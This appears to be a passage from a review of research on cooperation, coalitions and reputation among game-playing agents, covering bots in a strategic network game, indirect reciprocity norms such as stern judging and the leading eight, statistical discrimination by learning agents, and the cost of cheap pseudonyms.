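Skaggs and Crandall (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, tried to build bots whose groups behave like groups of people. They had records of 66 games and set aside 15 for testing. They compared two accounts of how people play. In one, a player returns what others did to it in the last round, as in Tit for Tat. In the other, a player reasons about communities, as the bots above do. They fitted each account in two ways. One fitted the average person and gave every bot the same or nearly the same settings. The other fitted a whole range of people and gave each bot different settings.

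They then measured how much the resulting groups differed from human groups on 11 features, including inequality, reciprocity and how sharply the players divided into camps.

| Account of human play | Distance when fitted to the average | Distance when fitted to the range |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the last move | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Reasoning about communities | 9.2 | 3.4 |

Only the community-based bots with varied settings were statistically indistinguishable from people on these features taken together. The bots fitted to the average gave away most of their tokens and rarely kept or attacked, so their groups were richer and more equal than human groups. A population of identical average players can therefore look much more cooperative than the varied population the average came from.

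Eight experienced players were also tested in games with the best-fitting bots, with four people and four bots in each game. The people correctly identified other players as human or bot 56.7% of the time, slightly less often than if they had called everyone a bot (57.1%). Eight people is a small sample, and the bots were still more consistent from round to round than people are.

In one of the eight games, two people attacked each other in round 9. In the next round, three of the four bots and both of the other people joined in against the less well-connected of the two. They seem to have chosen sides based on connections rather than aggression in round 9, since both of the original two had attacked.

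The people in this test used 15% of their tokens to attack, compared with 5% for the bots, and scored slightly lower. Skaggs and Crandall think the attacks may have lowered their scores by leading to retaliation and long fights. Attacking is the fastest way to gain points from players who don't keep their tokens or strike back, but these opponents often did at least one of these.

### Two attackers against eight bots

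The first community-based bots almost never attacked, which made them good trading partners. To test whether they could also defend one another, Skaggs and colleagues put eight of them in a game with two "Conspiring Autonomous Thieves". These attackers recognise each other by keeping all their tokens in the first round. From then on, they attack the weakest of the other players together. They never trade with each other and cooperate only by sparing each other and choosing the same victim.

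Skaggs and colleagues tested five sets of bots. The scores are averages after 30 rounds.

| How the bots got their settings | Bots' score | Attackers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved from random settings, without attackers | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved from random settings, with attackers | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Written by hand | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Evolved from the handwritten settings, without attackers | 9.4 | 144.9 |
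| Evolved from the handwritten settings, with attackers | 19.6 | 125.1 |

The bots in the first row are the kind that did nearly as well as people in the earlier study. Two attackers were enough to ruin them. Bots that evolved alongside attackers survived, but they did it by keeping all their tokens and no longer trading. Their score of 71.5 is close to the 74 that the equations give for 30 rounds of keeping.

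The handwritten settings made the bots retaliate for their friends. Several bots lost much of their score at the start, but all survived, disabled the attackers and then traded with one another. According to a later list of these settings, the bots never made unprovoked attacks, always kept at least a fifth of their tokens, and retaliated for a friend only against players that had attacked first or hit back too hard. They were peaceful towards everyone else, so they lost little trade by being willing to fight.

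### How evolution lost the winning strategy

The last two rows of the table are the most surprising. Evolution started from a strategy that beat the attackers and ended with bots that lost to them, even when the attackers were present throughout training.

Skaggs and colleagues attribute this to how evolution selected the bots, which rewarded each bot for its own score and so pushed the bots away from attacking. Selection may have had this effect because retaliating for a friend benefits a bot only if enough others do the same. A bot that attacks a defended player alone loses a fifth of its score in one round and has fewer tokens left for its own defence and its trading partners. Once mutations have made some bots less willing to join in, those that still retaliate do worse, and selection removes them. If there are no attackers in training, the willingness to retaliate has little use anyway.

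The same reasoning explains why evolution from random settings didn't produce the strategy. The first bot to retaliate for its friends would have had no other bots to help it, much like the lone cooperators in the simulations by Ashlock and colleagues.

Selection for individual success did not always produce the best individual defence. The bots in the last row ended at 19.6, but would have ended near 74 if they had kept their tokens. Skaggs and colleagues describe such outcomes as local minima, which are settings that no small change improves, although much better ones exist.

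### Training with like-minded peers

If a bot that retaliates needs others to join it, one solution is to train it among bots that will. In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (2026), Kretchmer and Crandall compared three ways of choosing a bot's companions during evolution: random members of the population, exact copies of the bot, or half of each. Every training game also included two attackers. Selection still depended on a bot's own final score, but among copies, a mutation that makes one bot retaliate makes all of them retaliate, so it can raise that score immediately.

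Kretchmer and Crandall also gave some bots a sense of fear and some the ability to chat. A bot's fear of a group rises with the group's past aggression, its size, its growth and the number of other players that say they fear it. If this fear passes a threshold, the bot considers attacking the group or keeping more tokens. In chat, bots can invite others to join a group, announce how they will use their tokens, accuse a player, express fear, and agree or disagree. A bot trusts another more if the other does what it announced, and gives more weight to accusations from those it trusts.

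They tested all 12 combinations in 100 games each, with eight bots against two attackers. Averaging their results over the combinations gives the effect of each change:

| | Bots' average score | Attackers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random companions | 84 | 1.6 |
| Trained with half copies | 146 | 2.7 |
| Trained with copies only | 163 | 2.9 |
| Without chat | 120 | 3.6 |
| With chat | 142 | 1.2 |
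| Without fear | 131 | 2.7 |
| With fear | 131 | 2.1 |

Training with copies nearly doubled the bots' own score, a much larger effect than that of chat, while fear made no difference to it on average. The attackers scored low in every condition, lowest with chat and slightly higher when the bots had trained with copies. Training with copies therefore let the bots prosper while still defeating the attackers, though no more thoroughly. Bots trained with random companions kept 74–83% of their tokens, while those trained with copies kept 34–44% and gave away most of the rest.

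Kretchmer and Crandall count an attacker as "mitigated" if it ends with fewer than 5 points. By that measure, the earlier bots that had learned to hoard their tokens were among the most successful, mitigating 99% of attackers. Yet these bots averaged only 72 points themselves, so the measure can't distinguish a population that defends itself together from one whose members all hoard their tokens.

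The 99% figure also needs explaining, because attackers facing bots trained in this way ended with 65.3 points in the 2024 paper but 0.39 in the 2026 paper. The bots' own scores were almost the same (71.5 and 71.77). Neither paper explains the difference, but they describe the attackers differently. The 2024 attackers use only the tokens they need to reduce a victim to zero and keep the rest, or keep all of them if no target is available. The 2026 attackers spend all their tokens on attacks in every round after the first, as long as any victim has points left. Over 30 rounds, a player that keeps all its tokens falls from 100 points to 74, while one whose attacks always fail falls to about 0.1. The change in the attackers' rule therefore probably explains the difference. If so, the 2026 attackers lost their points by spending tokens on failed attacks, and the hoarding bots didn't have to do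 anything to them.

The bots trained with copies also cooperated well when there were no attackers. In groups of ten of their own kind, they averaged 243–283 points, compared with 119–143 for bots trained with random companions. They did less well in groups with five of the bots that imitate people. Without chat or fear, they averaged 200 points, while the human-like bots averaged 321. In many of these games everyone's score rose together, but in others a few human-like bots became powerful and then destroyed the rest, including some of their own kind. Kretchmer and Crandall never saw a bot trained with copies do this.

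With chat, the gap nearly closed, to 230 against 244. The only enemies in training were the two attackers, which are hostile from the start, and the bots never learned to use fear against a partner that turns hostile later. Fear should have helped against partners that grow too strong, since the bots can fear growth.

Training with copies also requires someone to control the training of most of the group. The half-and-half condition is more realistic for agents with different owners, and it kept most of the benefit. But the bots in the main tests all came from the best 25 of the same evolved population, so they had probably inherited similar behavior. The researchers supplied a similarity that a mixed population lacks, as did Wang and colleagues, whose agents learned to cooperate when a shared reward network gave them a common disposition.

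### What players can see of one another

A player can retaliate for a friend only if it knows who attacked the friend. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) varied how much players could observe and asked which strategies would last. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that score above average become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population uses it, no other strategy can spread from a few players to the rest.

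| What players can observe and respond to | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Only the behaviour of society as a whole | Players that keep all their tokens take over |
| How each other player has treated them | Reciprocators do well, but parasites persist |
| How the other players treat one another as well | Cooperation is normal, with some exploitation of weak players |

When players see only the overall behaviour, they can't reward a generous player or punish an aggressive one. This leads to the same free-riding seen in games where everyone contributes to a common fund.

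Players who can track how each of the others has treated them can return gifts and strike back at attackers. Skaggs and Crandall tested a parasite strategy and six reciprocal strategies, which differed in what they did with spare tokens. The parasite attacks a random target with all its tokens until the target is weak, then moves on to another. Three strategies were evolutionarily stable: the parasite, a reciprocal strategy that gave its spare tokens to random players, and one that gave them preferentially to players with more influence. Under the last strategy, the players that receive the most gifts get them partly because they already have influence, whether or not they are especially generous.

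In mixed societies, the parasites settled at 30–40% of the population. When the same societies started without parasites, they moved towards cooperation. In this setting only the victim of an attack can respond to it, and under the equations one player can do little against a strong attacker.

Players who can see how others treat one another can protect a friend or punish someone who attacks a stranger, and Skaggs and Crandall found that cooperation became the norm. But players can also see who is weak and has nobody to defend them. Depending on a society's initial norms, limited attacks on these players were often profitable and became accepted.

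Societies dominated by these exploiters often had the highest productivity, even though attacking creates no points. With the game's usual parameters, a society can grow faster than another only if its players give away a larger share of their tokens, weighted by score, or waste fewer on attacks. The exploiters must therefore have been trading intensively with one another while they took points from the weak. Judged only by how much they gave, they would have ranked among the most cooperative players in the game.

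## How reputation is computed, and when a good name does not mean cooperation

Players of the Junior High Game who can see how others treat one another still have to draw their own conclusions. A reputation saves them this work by summarizing an agent's past acts in a rating that others can look up. An assessment rule determines the rating, and under some rules the agent that cooperates most doesn't get the best reputation.

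### Helping someone who will never repay you

Tit for Tat and grim trigger are forms of direct reciprocity, in which an agent responds to what its partner did to it. In indirect reciprocity, I help you, third parties see it, and one of them later helps me, even if you and I never meet again.

The usual model is a one-sided version of the donation game. In each meeting, only one agent, the donor, decides whether to help the other, the recipient. Helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient a benefit b.

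Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each agent an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the agent helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. Each agent helps only recipients whose score is at least k, a threshold that differs between agents. In one simulation, 100 agents started with random thresholds, had 125 meetings per generation and left offspring in proportion to the points they earned. After 166 generations, every agent had a threshold of 0, so each helped any recipient that had helped at least as often as it had refused.

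Nowak and Sigmund also derived a condition for such cooperation to last, using a simpler score that records only an agent's last act as donor. Suppose donors know a recipient's score with probability q, and help unless they know that it last refused. An agent that refuses saves c. When it is next a recipient, it loses b if the donor knows about the refusal. Refusing therefore costs more than it saves only if

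q × b > c, or q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the recipient's record in more than a third (c/b) of meetings. Under grim trigger, the same threshold applies to the chance of another round with the same partner.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Agents must also play long enough for a bad name to hurt them, on average more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds. When b = 3c, the threshold is two rounds if donors always know the recipient's record and five if they know it half the time. Even then, defectors win if too few agents discriminate between good and bad recipients.

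Population size affects cooperation because it changes how much donors know. When about ten agents saw each meeting, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population with 20 agents, 47% with 50 and 18% with 100.

People also respond to each other's records. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which Swiss students, in groups of ten, could pay 2 francs to give another student 4. They used pseudonyms, saw the recipient's earlier choices and knew that the recipient could not repay them directly. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) cite this experiment in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* as one of the studies in which a good reputation made people more likely to receive help. They also note that some people in such experiments never help, some always help, and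 others use more complicated rules.

### Four ways to judge an act

Image scoring considers only what the donor did. The other three rules below also consider whether the recipient had a good or bad name.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
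| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

All four rules judge acts toward good recipients in the same way. They differ only when the recipient is bad. In that case, simple standing gives the donor a good name for either helping or refusing, shunning for neither, image scoring only for helping, and stern judging only for refusing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, gave stern judging its name after it emerged in their simulations of evolving norms. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since a donor always has exactly one act that earns a good name.

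The last four columns show how often an agent gets a good verdict as the donor in ten meetings, six with good recipients and four with bad ones.

| Agent | Helps | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Helps only the good | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Never helps | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

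Under image scoring, an agent's reputation is its cooperation rate. Under stern judging, an agent that always helps has a worse reputation than one that helps in only six meetings out of ten. Simple standing and shunning give these two agents the same reputation. Under both simple standing and stern judging, an agent that never helps is still judged good in four meetings out of ten, because in those meetings it refused a bad recipient.

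In Tennant and colleagues' work, the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents learned to cooperate with everyone, so they resemble the agent in the first row. Under stern judging, helping bad recipients would hurt their reputation, by an amount that depends on how many of the recipients they meet are bad. If 19 out of 20 recipients are good, an agent that always helps gets a good verdict 95% of the time.

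Verdicts matter because other agents act on them. Suppose every donor helps only recipients with a good name, and the agent is a recipient as often as it is a donor. For each pair of meetings, one in each role, it earns on average 3 × (its share of good verdicts) − (the share of its meetings as a donor in which it helps).

| Agent | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
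| Always helps | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Helps only the good | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Never helps | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Under stern judging, the agent that always helps earns even less than the one that never helps, but it earns the most under image scoring. The image scoring result causes a problem, although it sounds fair.

### The dispute over image scoring

Image scoring deters defectors only if some agents refuse to help them. But an agent that refuses a bad recipient saves 1 point and loses its good name, which is worth 3. It would do better to help everyone, as the first column shows, and if all agents did that, defectors would go unpunished. Nowak and Sigmund noted that an agent lowers its own score when it punishes low scorers. As Hilbe and colleagues recount, Leimar and Hammerstein objected in 2001 that agents may therefore stop punishing defectors to protect their own scores.

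Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations already showed some instability, even though donors lost only a tenth of what recipients gained. When they allowed mutations, the population went through endless cycles. Discriminating agents replaced defectors, and then agents that always help spread by chance, because without defectors they did just as well as discriminating agents. This let the defectors return. Cooperation lasted much longer when the simulations left out agents that always help.

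*A tale of two defectors* proves that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors, but standing can. Suppose all agents share the same opinions and help only good agents, each is a donor once per round, and one in 20 attempts to help fails. Under image scoring, a donor gets a good name only if it meets a good recipient and its help succeeds, so the share of good agents falls by 5% per round and halves in about 14 rounds. Under simple standing, donors that refuse a bad recipient also get a good name, so the share stays near 95%.

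In the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015), image scoring led to almost maximal cooperation when agents could give to anyone in their group or to no one, but produced cycles when pairs were random. An agent that can pick a good recipient doesn't have to damage its own score by refusing a bad one. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) treats it as settled that image scoring is too simple to maintain cooperation, but that conclusion comes mostly from models in which agents can't choose whom they meet. When agents can choose partners, a simple score that matches the cooperation rate may work better than the dispute over image scoring suggests.

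The other response to the objection was to judge acts in context. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa considered rules that take account of both the donor's and the recipient's existing reputations. Each can be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse, so a rule must assign the donor a new reputation in each of eight cases. A strategy combines such a rule with a choice of whether to help for each of the four combinations of reputations. That makes 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 strategies, of which only eight, the "leading eight", keep a population cooperating and resist invasion by any other.

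All eight rules give a donor a good name for helping a good recipient and a bad name for refusing one. They also let a good donor keep its good name when it refuses a bad recipient. They differ on the remaining three cases: a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses one. Each of these cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, which both give a bad name to a good donor that refuses a bad recipient.

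*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since identified all the stable rules for populations with shared opinions, allowing for errors and for additional actions such as costly punishment. Its analysis reproduces the leading eight.

But a stable rule doesn't ensure that agents will learn to cooperate. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, imposed stern judging on populations of ten Q-learning agents. When the benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, the agents cooperated barely more than under an ineffective rule, although evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only 40%. Universal defection remains an equilibrium because a good name brings no benefit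 if no one acts on reputations. Adding agents with fixed strategies was one of the remedies that worked.

### When agents judge for themselves

The leading eight were found on the assumption that everyone holds the same opinion of each agent. Hilbe and colleagues dropped this assumption in a model where each agent keeps its own list of who is good and bad, misses some acts and misreads others.

A single mistaken judgment can have lasting effects. Suppose agent A wrongly concludes that agent B is bad and refuses to help it. The other agents think B is good, so they judge A to be bad, even though A followed the same rule they do. How far the disagreement spreads depends on the rule. The next table shows what happens when two observers disagree about a recipient and then watch a donor help or refuse it.

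| Rule | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Both judge the donor good | Both judge the donor bad |
| Simple standing | Both judge the donor good | They disagree about the donor |
| Stern judging | They disagree about the donor | They disagree about the donor |
| Shunning | They disagree about the donor | Both judge the donor bad |

When two observers disagree about an agent, stern judging always makes them disagree about whoever next helps or refuses to help that agent. The lack of ambiguity that Pacheco and colleagues praised is therefore a weakness when observers don't share their opinions.

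Hilbe and colleagues tested each of the leading eight in populations of 50. Agents could follow the rule, always help, or never help, and they tended to imitate more successful agents. An agent who received help gained five times what the helper lost. Agents saw 90% of others' acts and misread 5% of what they saw. The middle columns show the verdicts on which the eight rules differ, and the last column shows how often agents followed the rule as the population evolved.

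| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
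| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% |

The four rules that almost disappeared, L3 to L6, all let a bad agent regain a good name by refusing to help another bad agent. Defectors can therefore restore their reputations by meeting one another. In populations split equally among rule-followers, agents that always help, and agents that never do, followers of these four rules considered between 31% and 50% of the defectors good. The highest figure was for stern judging, whose followers ended up with essentially random opinions of everyone, so they could not tell from an agent's reputation whether it cooperated.

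The 50% for judging is misleading, because its followers came to consider everyone bad and helped no one. Consistent standing did best, but it had only two competitors in these simulations, and cooperation rarely exceeded 65% even when the strategy was common. In further tests, strategies that differed from consistent standing in a single verdict or action could sometimes invade a population that used it.

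### How one rule can split a population

Private opinions can also divide a population into hostile groups, even if nobody misreads anything. *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (Oishi, Shimada and Ito, 2012) models agents who see every act correctly, use the same rule and help only those they consider good. They differ only in their initial opinions, which are set at random so that each agent considers any given agent good with probability p.

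Under most rules of this kind, all observers judge at least one act the same way, so their opinions eventually converge. Simple standing leads to everyone helping everyone, shunning leads to nobody helping, and image scoring can lead to either outcome.

Stern judging differs because two observers agree about a donor exactly when they already agree about the recipient. Over time, the population splits into two groups with opposite opinions of every agent. Each agent helps those its own group considers good and refuses the rest, so its group always approves of what it does. Each group therefore comes to regard its own members as good and all outsiders as bad. The groups' shares of the population are p and 1 − p.

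These groups are coalitions in the sense used here, because their members cooperate with one another but not with outsiders. Oishi and colleagues' agents all follow the same strategy, so coalitions can form without a difference in objectives.

The split also affects what a reputation measures. If p is 0.7, an agent in the larger group helps in about 70% of its meetings, and about 70% of the population considers it good. For an agent in the smaller group, both figures are about 30%. Reputation and cooperation rate would then be correlated across the population, but both would depend only on the size of an agent's group, since all the agents have the same disposition to help those they consider good.

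A defector can exploit the division. If it refuses a member of one group, the other group approves, so it always has a good name with someone. Oishi and colleagues prove that defectors can't invade if b/c exceeds

½ × [1/(2p − 1)² + 1].

This threshold is about 1.3 when the larger group contains 90% of the population, 3.6 when it contains 70% and 13 when it contains 60%. With b = 3 and c = 1, the larger group must contain more than about 72% of the population. Two hostile groups of nearly equal size are therefore the most vulnerable to defectors.

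Errors probably explain why the same rule produced a clean split in one case and random opinions in Hilbe and colleagues' model. Their agents misread acts all the time, which would keep groups from settling. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (Bae, Shimada and Baek, 2025) studies an intermediate case, in which mistakes are so rare that the population settles after each one.

They used judging (L8), under which a bad agent that refuses another bad agent stays bad. My enemy's enemy is then not necessarily my friend, so the population can split into any number of groups. Mistakes move agents between them:

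- If a member of a group of ten mistakes a friend for a bad agent, it has a one in ten chance of ending up alone. Otherwise the group recovers.
- If an agent on its own mistakes a member of a group of nine for a good agent, it has a one in ten chance of joining that group.
- If a member of one group mistakes an outsider for a good agent and helps it, the outsider's group may come to regard the helper as good while its old friends turn against it. It then changes groups.

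In the long run, one very large group exists alongside many small ones. Around 30% of opinions are good, compared with 50% under stern judging.

Bae and colleagues point out that hostile groups can also arise without any assessment rule, for example if people befriend only those who wear the same colour. In a mixed population, agents that cooperated only with their own type would produce the same pattern. We therefore can't tell from a map of who helps whom whether different objectives or conflicting judgements divided the agents. To find out, researchers could check whether the members of each group share an objective, and whether the groups dissolve when all agents receive the same reputations.

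### Restoring agreement

Gossip can align opinions if it reaches enough of the population. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population divided into "gossip groups", whose members share opinions but may disagree with other groups. Even when every group used the same rule, cooperation declined rapidly as the number of groups grew. With two groups of equal size, a donor and a random recipient belong to the same group about half the time, but with ten equal groups, they do so only about a tenth of the time. Cooperation declined less when individuals dealt mostly with members of their own group.

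Gossip that stays within groups can also create favouritism. In the model of *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012), agents shared reputations only within their group and came to favour its members under both simple standing and stern judging. The same could happen if each owner's agents shared records only with one another. More gossip is not always better, because its effect depends on whether it crosses group boundaries.

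An institution that issues one verdict for everyone would remove the disagreement. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model in effect assumes such a central authority. Opinions would agree even when the authority is wrong, because everyone adopts its mistakes. But if the authority wrongly labels an agent bad, the whole population stops helping that agent until its next good verdict. With private opinions, only those who misread the agent's act would stop helping.

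Agents could also judge each other less often. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) describes a "staying" rule, which leaves a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. The only difference from the judging rule is that a good donor that helps a bad recipient keeps its good reputation. According to Bae and colleagues, that change is enough for the population to form a single friendly group instead of many hostile ones. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, where errors were frequent, staying was one of only three rules that supported any cooperation, though agents followed it less than a quarter of the time.

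A final proposal is to replace the two labels with a numerical score, as in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. For example, observers might score each agent from 0 to 10, add or subtract a point for each act, and treat anyone with at least 5 as good. If one observer misreads an act by an agent with 9 points, the scores will differ, but every observer will still treat the agent as good. The disagreement therefore doesn't affect what the observers do, and has less chance to spread. The same tolerance protects an agent that has built up a good name and then stops cooperating. With 9 points, it could refuse four good recipients in a row and still be treated as good.

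## Popular without cooperating, cooperative without being popular

Under stern judging, an agent can lose its good reputation by helping a recipient with a bad one, and a cooperator can be popular mainly with agents that intend to exploit it. But an agent's popularity may not match how much it cooperates even when choosers want cooperative partners without intending to exploit them and judge acts by a sensible rule. Choosers may rely on something easier to see than conduct, agents can manipulate the records, and group members may turn against whoever gives the most.

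### Choosing partners by colour

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone can't observe a partner's suitability and relies on a visible trait that has gone with it in the past. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues tested whether learning agents do this in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021). In their game, six players pair up to row boats across a river and collect apples on the other side. A player can paddle, which is fast if its partner paddles too, or flail, which is slow but doesn't depend on the partner. A player who paddles while its partner flails loses half a point. The game is a stag hunt, so a player does best by paddling with another paddler.

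Every player is purple or teal and wears a four-pixel badge that identifies it for one episode. Each learner trained among 20 bots, ten purple and ten teal. Ten of the bots always paddled and the other ten always flailed. Only the link between colour and behaviour varied, with the number of purple paddlers going from zero to ten in steps of one. In a group with nine purple paddlers, for example, one purple bot flailed and one teal bot paddled, so a learner that judged bots by colour alone would misjudge two of the 20.

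The researchers then tested each learner in 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour had nothing to do with their conduct. They counted its partners and calculated a discrimination index:

D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|,

where PC is the number of times the learner shared a boat with a purple cooperator, TD the number of times it did so with a teal defector, and so on. Suppose that a learner's 50 partners are 20 purple cooperators, 20 purple defectors, five teal cooperators and five teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. In simulations, an agent that chose at random nearly always scored between −10 and 10, one that chose only by colour between 28 and 48, and one that chose only by conduct between −48 and −28.

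| Races per episode | Memory | Average index, first race | Average index, last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 | No | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 | Yes | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The averages combine groups with very different results. The index rose roughly in proportion to how strongly colour was linked to conduct in training. Learners from the evenly mixed group scored slightly below zero in the last race, while those from the most biased groups often chose almost entirely by colour. Memory and additional races both reduced discrimination, but even learners with memory and eight races didn't reliably ignore colour.

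This habit lowers an agent's score. Suppose half the possible partners cooperate, and an agent gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating with a defector. By the formulas of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, an agent that always chooses by colour, the strategy closest to what the learners did, can expect 12 points over eight races. An agent that starts with colour but stays with the first cooperator it finds can expect about 21, and one that watches everybody during the first race and then chooses only cooperators can expect 22.5.

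The learners had reason to rely on colour, because it predicted conduct in most of the training groups. Popularity and cooperation would therefore have gone together there, with a few exceptions. The gap between them widened when the learners kept relying on colour in a population where it meant nothing. The badge was also harder to see than the colour. Agents that can look up a partner's name and record may rely less on markers, although a record doesn't help them judge a newcomer.

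### When reputation becomes the goal

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave agents a direct interest in their reputation. Their agents played Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean the river. Each agent's intrinsic reward, which it received on top of its points from the game, was

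−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0),

where c measures the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the average for its group of five. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind the average cost an agent about 15 times as much as being equally far ahead. An agent one unit behind lost about 2.7 points at every time step, while an apple was worth 1. The formula has the same shape as inequity aversion but compares contributions, not payoffs. Old contributions fade by 3% per step, so half of an agent's reputation disappears in about 23 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

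Agents in the identifiable condition knew how much every group member had cleaned, while those in the anonymous condition could track only members within nine squares. Then 120 people played a similar version in groups of five. When players were identifiable, each had a different colour and everyone saw a bar showing each member's contribution. When they were anonymous, the other players looked alike and each person saw only their own bar.

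| | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, per group | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Points, per group | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Turn-taking at the river (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Division of the river into territories (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The two versions had different settings, so only the changes are comparable. The changes all went in the same direction but were larger for the agents, which cleaned 41% more when identifiable, while people cleaned about 18% more. McKee and colleagues trained the agents before looking for turn-taking in the human data, which makes the match more convincing than if they had adjusted the model to fit that data.

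People gave up apples to clean. For each step a person cleaned beyond the group's average, they collected about one apple fewer than the average member, while each extra step in the group's average went with 3.7 more apples per person. On a seven-point scale of how much they had worried about what others thought of their cleaning, people averaged 4.0 for the identifiable condition and 1.8 for the anonymous one. They couldn't choose partners, so a good reputation couldn't bring them better ones within the game. But they could give up 4 points to take 40 from another player, and free-riders are easier to fine when everyone can see who they are, so fear of fines may explain some of the extra cleaning in the identifiable condition.

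The motive produced real contributions in this model partly because the researchers defined it as wanting to match peers, which is not quite the same as wanting to look good to them. An agent's own cleaning counts towards its reward even if nobody sees it. Anonymity affects only what the agent knows about the others. The agent doesn't see the cleaning that distant members do, so it underestimates the average and has less to match.

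If the reward depended on time spent at the river, an agent could stand there and do nothing. If it depended on what the peers saw, the agent would gain nothing by cleaning out of sight. One could check for this by comparing how much an agent cleans near others with how much it cleans alone. An agent that stops cleaning when alone has a better reputation than its cooperation justifies.

Even an accurate count doesn't guarantee much cooperation. The penalty is zero whenever all five members clean equally, including when none of them cleans, so they need another incentive to start cleaning, such as the apples.

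### Discarding a bad name

A bad reputation deters cheating only if the cheater has to keep it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a population in which anyone can take a new name for free. Players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. In each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

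If players can't change their names, full cooperation is stable when they defect only against those who broke this rule in the previous period. If they can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for good.

A more robust solution is to treat newcomers badly. In the strategy that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans defect against newcomers just often enough to make cheating unprofitable. A veteran that cheats gains 1 point. If it is still playing in the next period, it returns as a newcomer, loses 2 points if a veteran exploits it, and can no longer exploit newcomers itself. In a large population with few errors, the gain and the expected loss balance when veterans defect against newcomers with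 probability

1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the players leave each period, this is about 58%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do significantly better. If the population is large, errors are rare but do happen, and α is below 0.3, the highest average payoff per period is

1 − α/(2 − α),

or about 0.95 when α is 0.1, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Over its whole stay, a player loses only about half a point on average, so the cost is small if players stay for a long time.

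The effect on reputation is larger than this suggests. A newcomer that has always cooperated gets the same treatment as a cheater that has just changed its name. Veterans keep their good standing while they exploit newcomers, because the strategy requires that exploitation. Friedman and Resnick give a real example from the online trade in cards for the game Magic, where the trader without an established reputation had to send their card first and hope the other trader would send one back.

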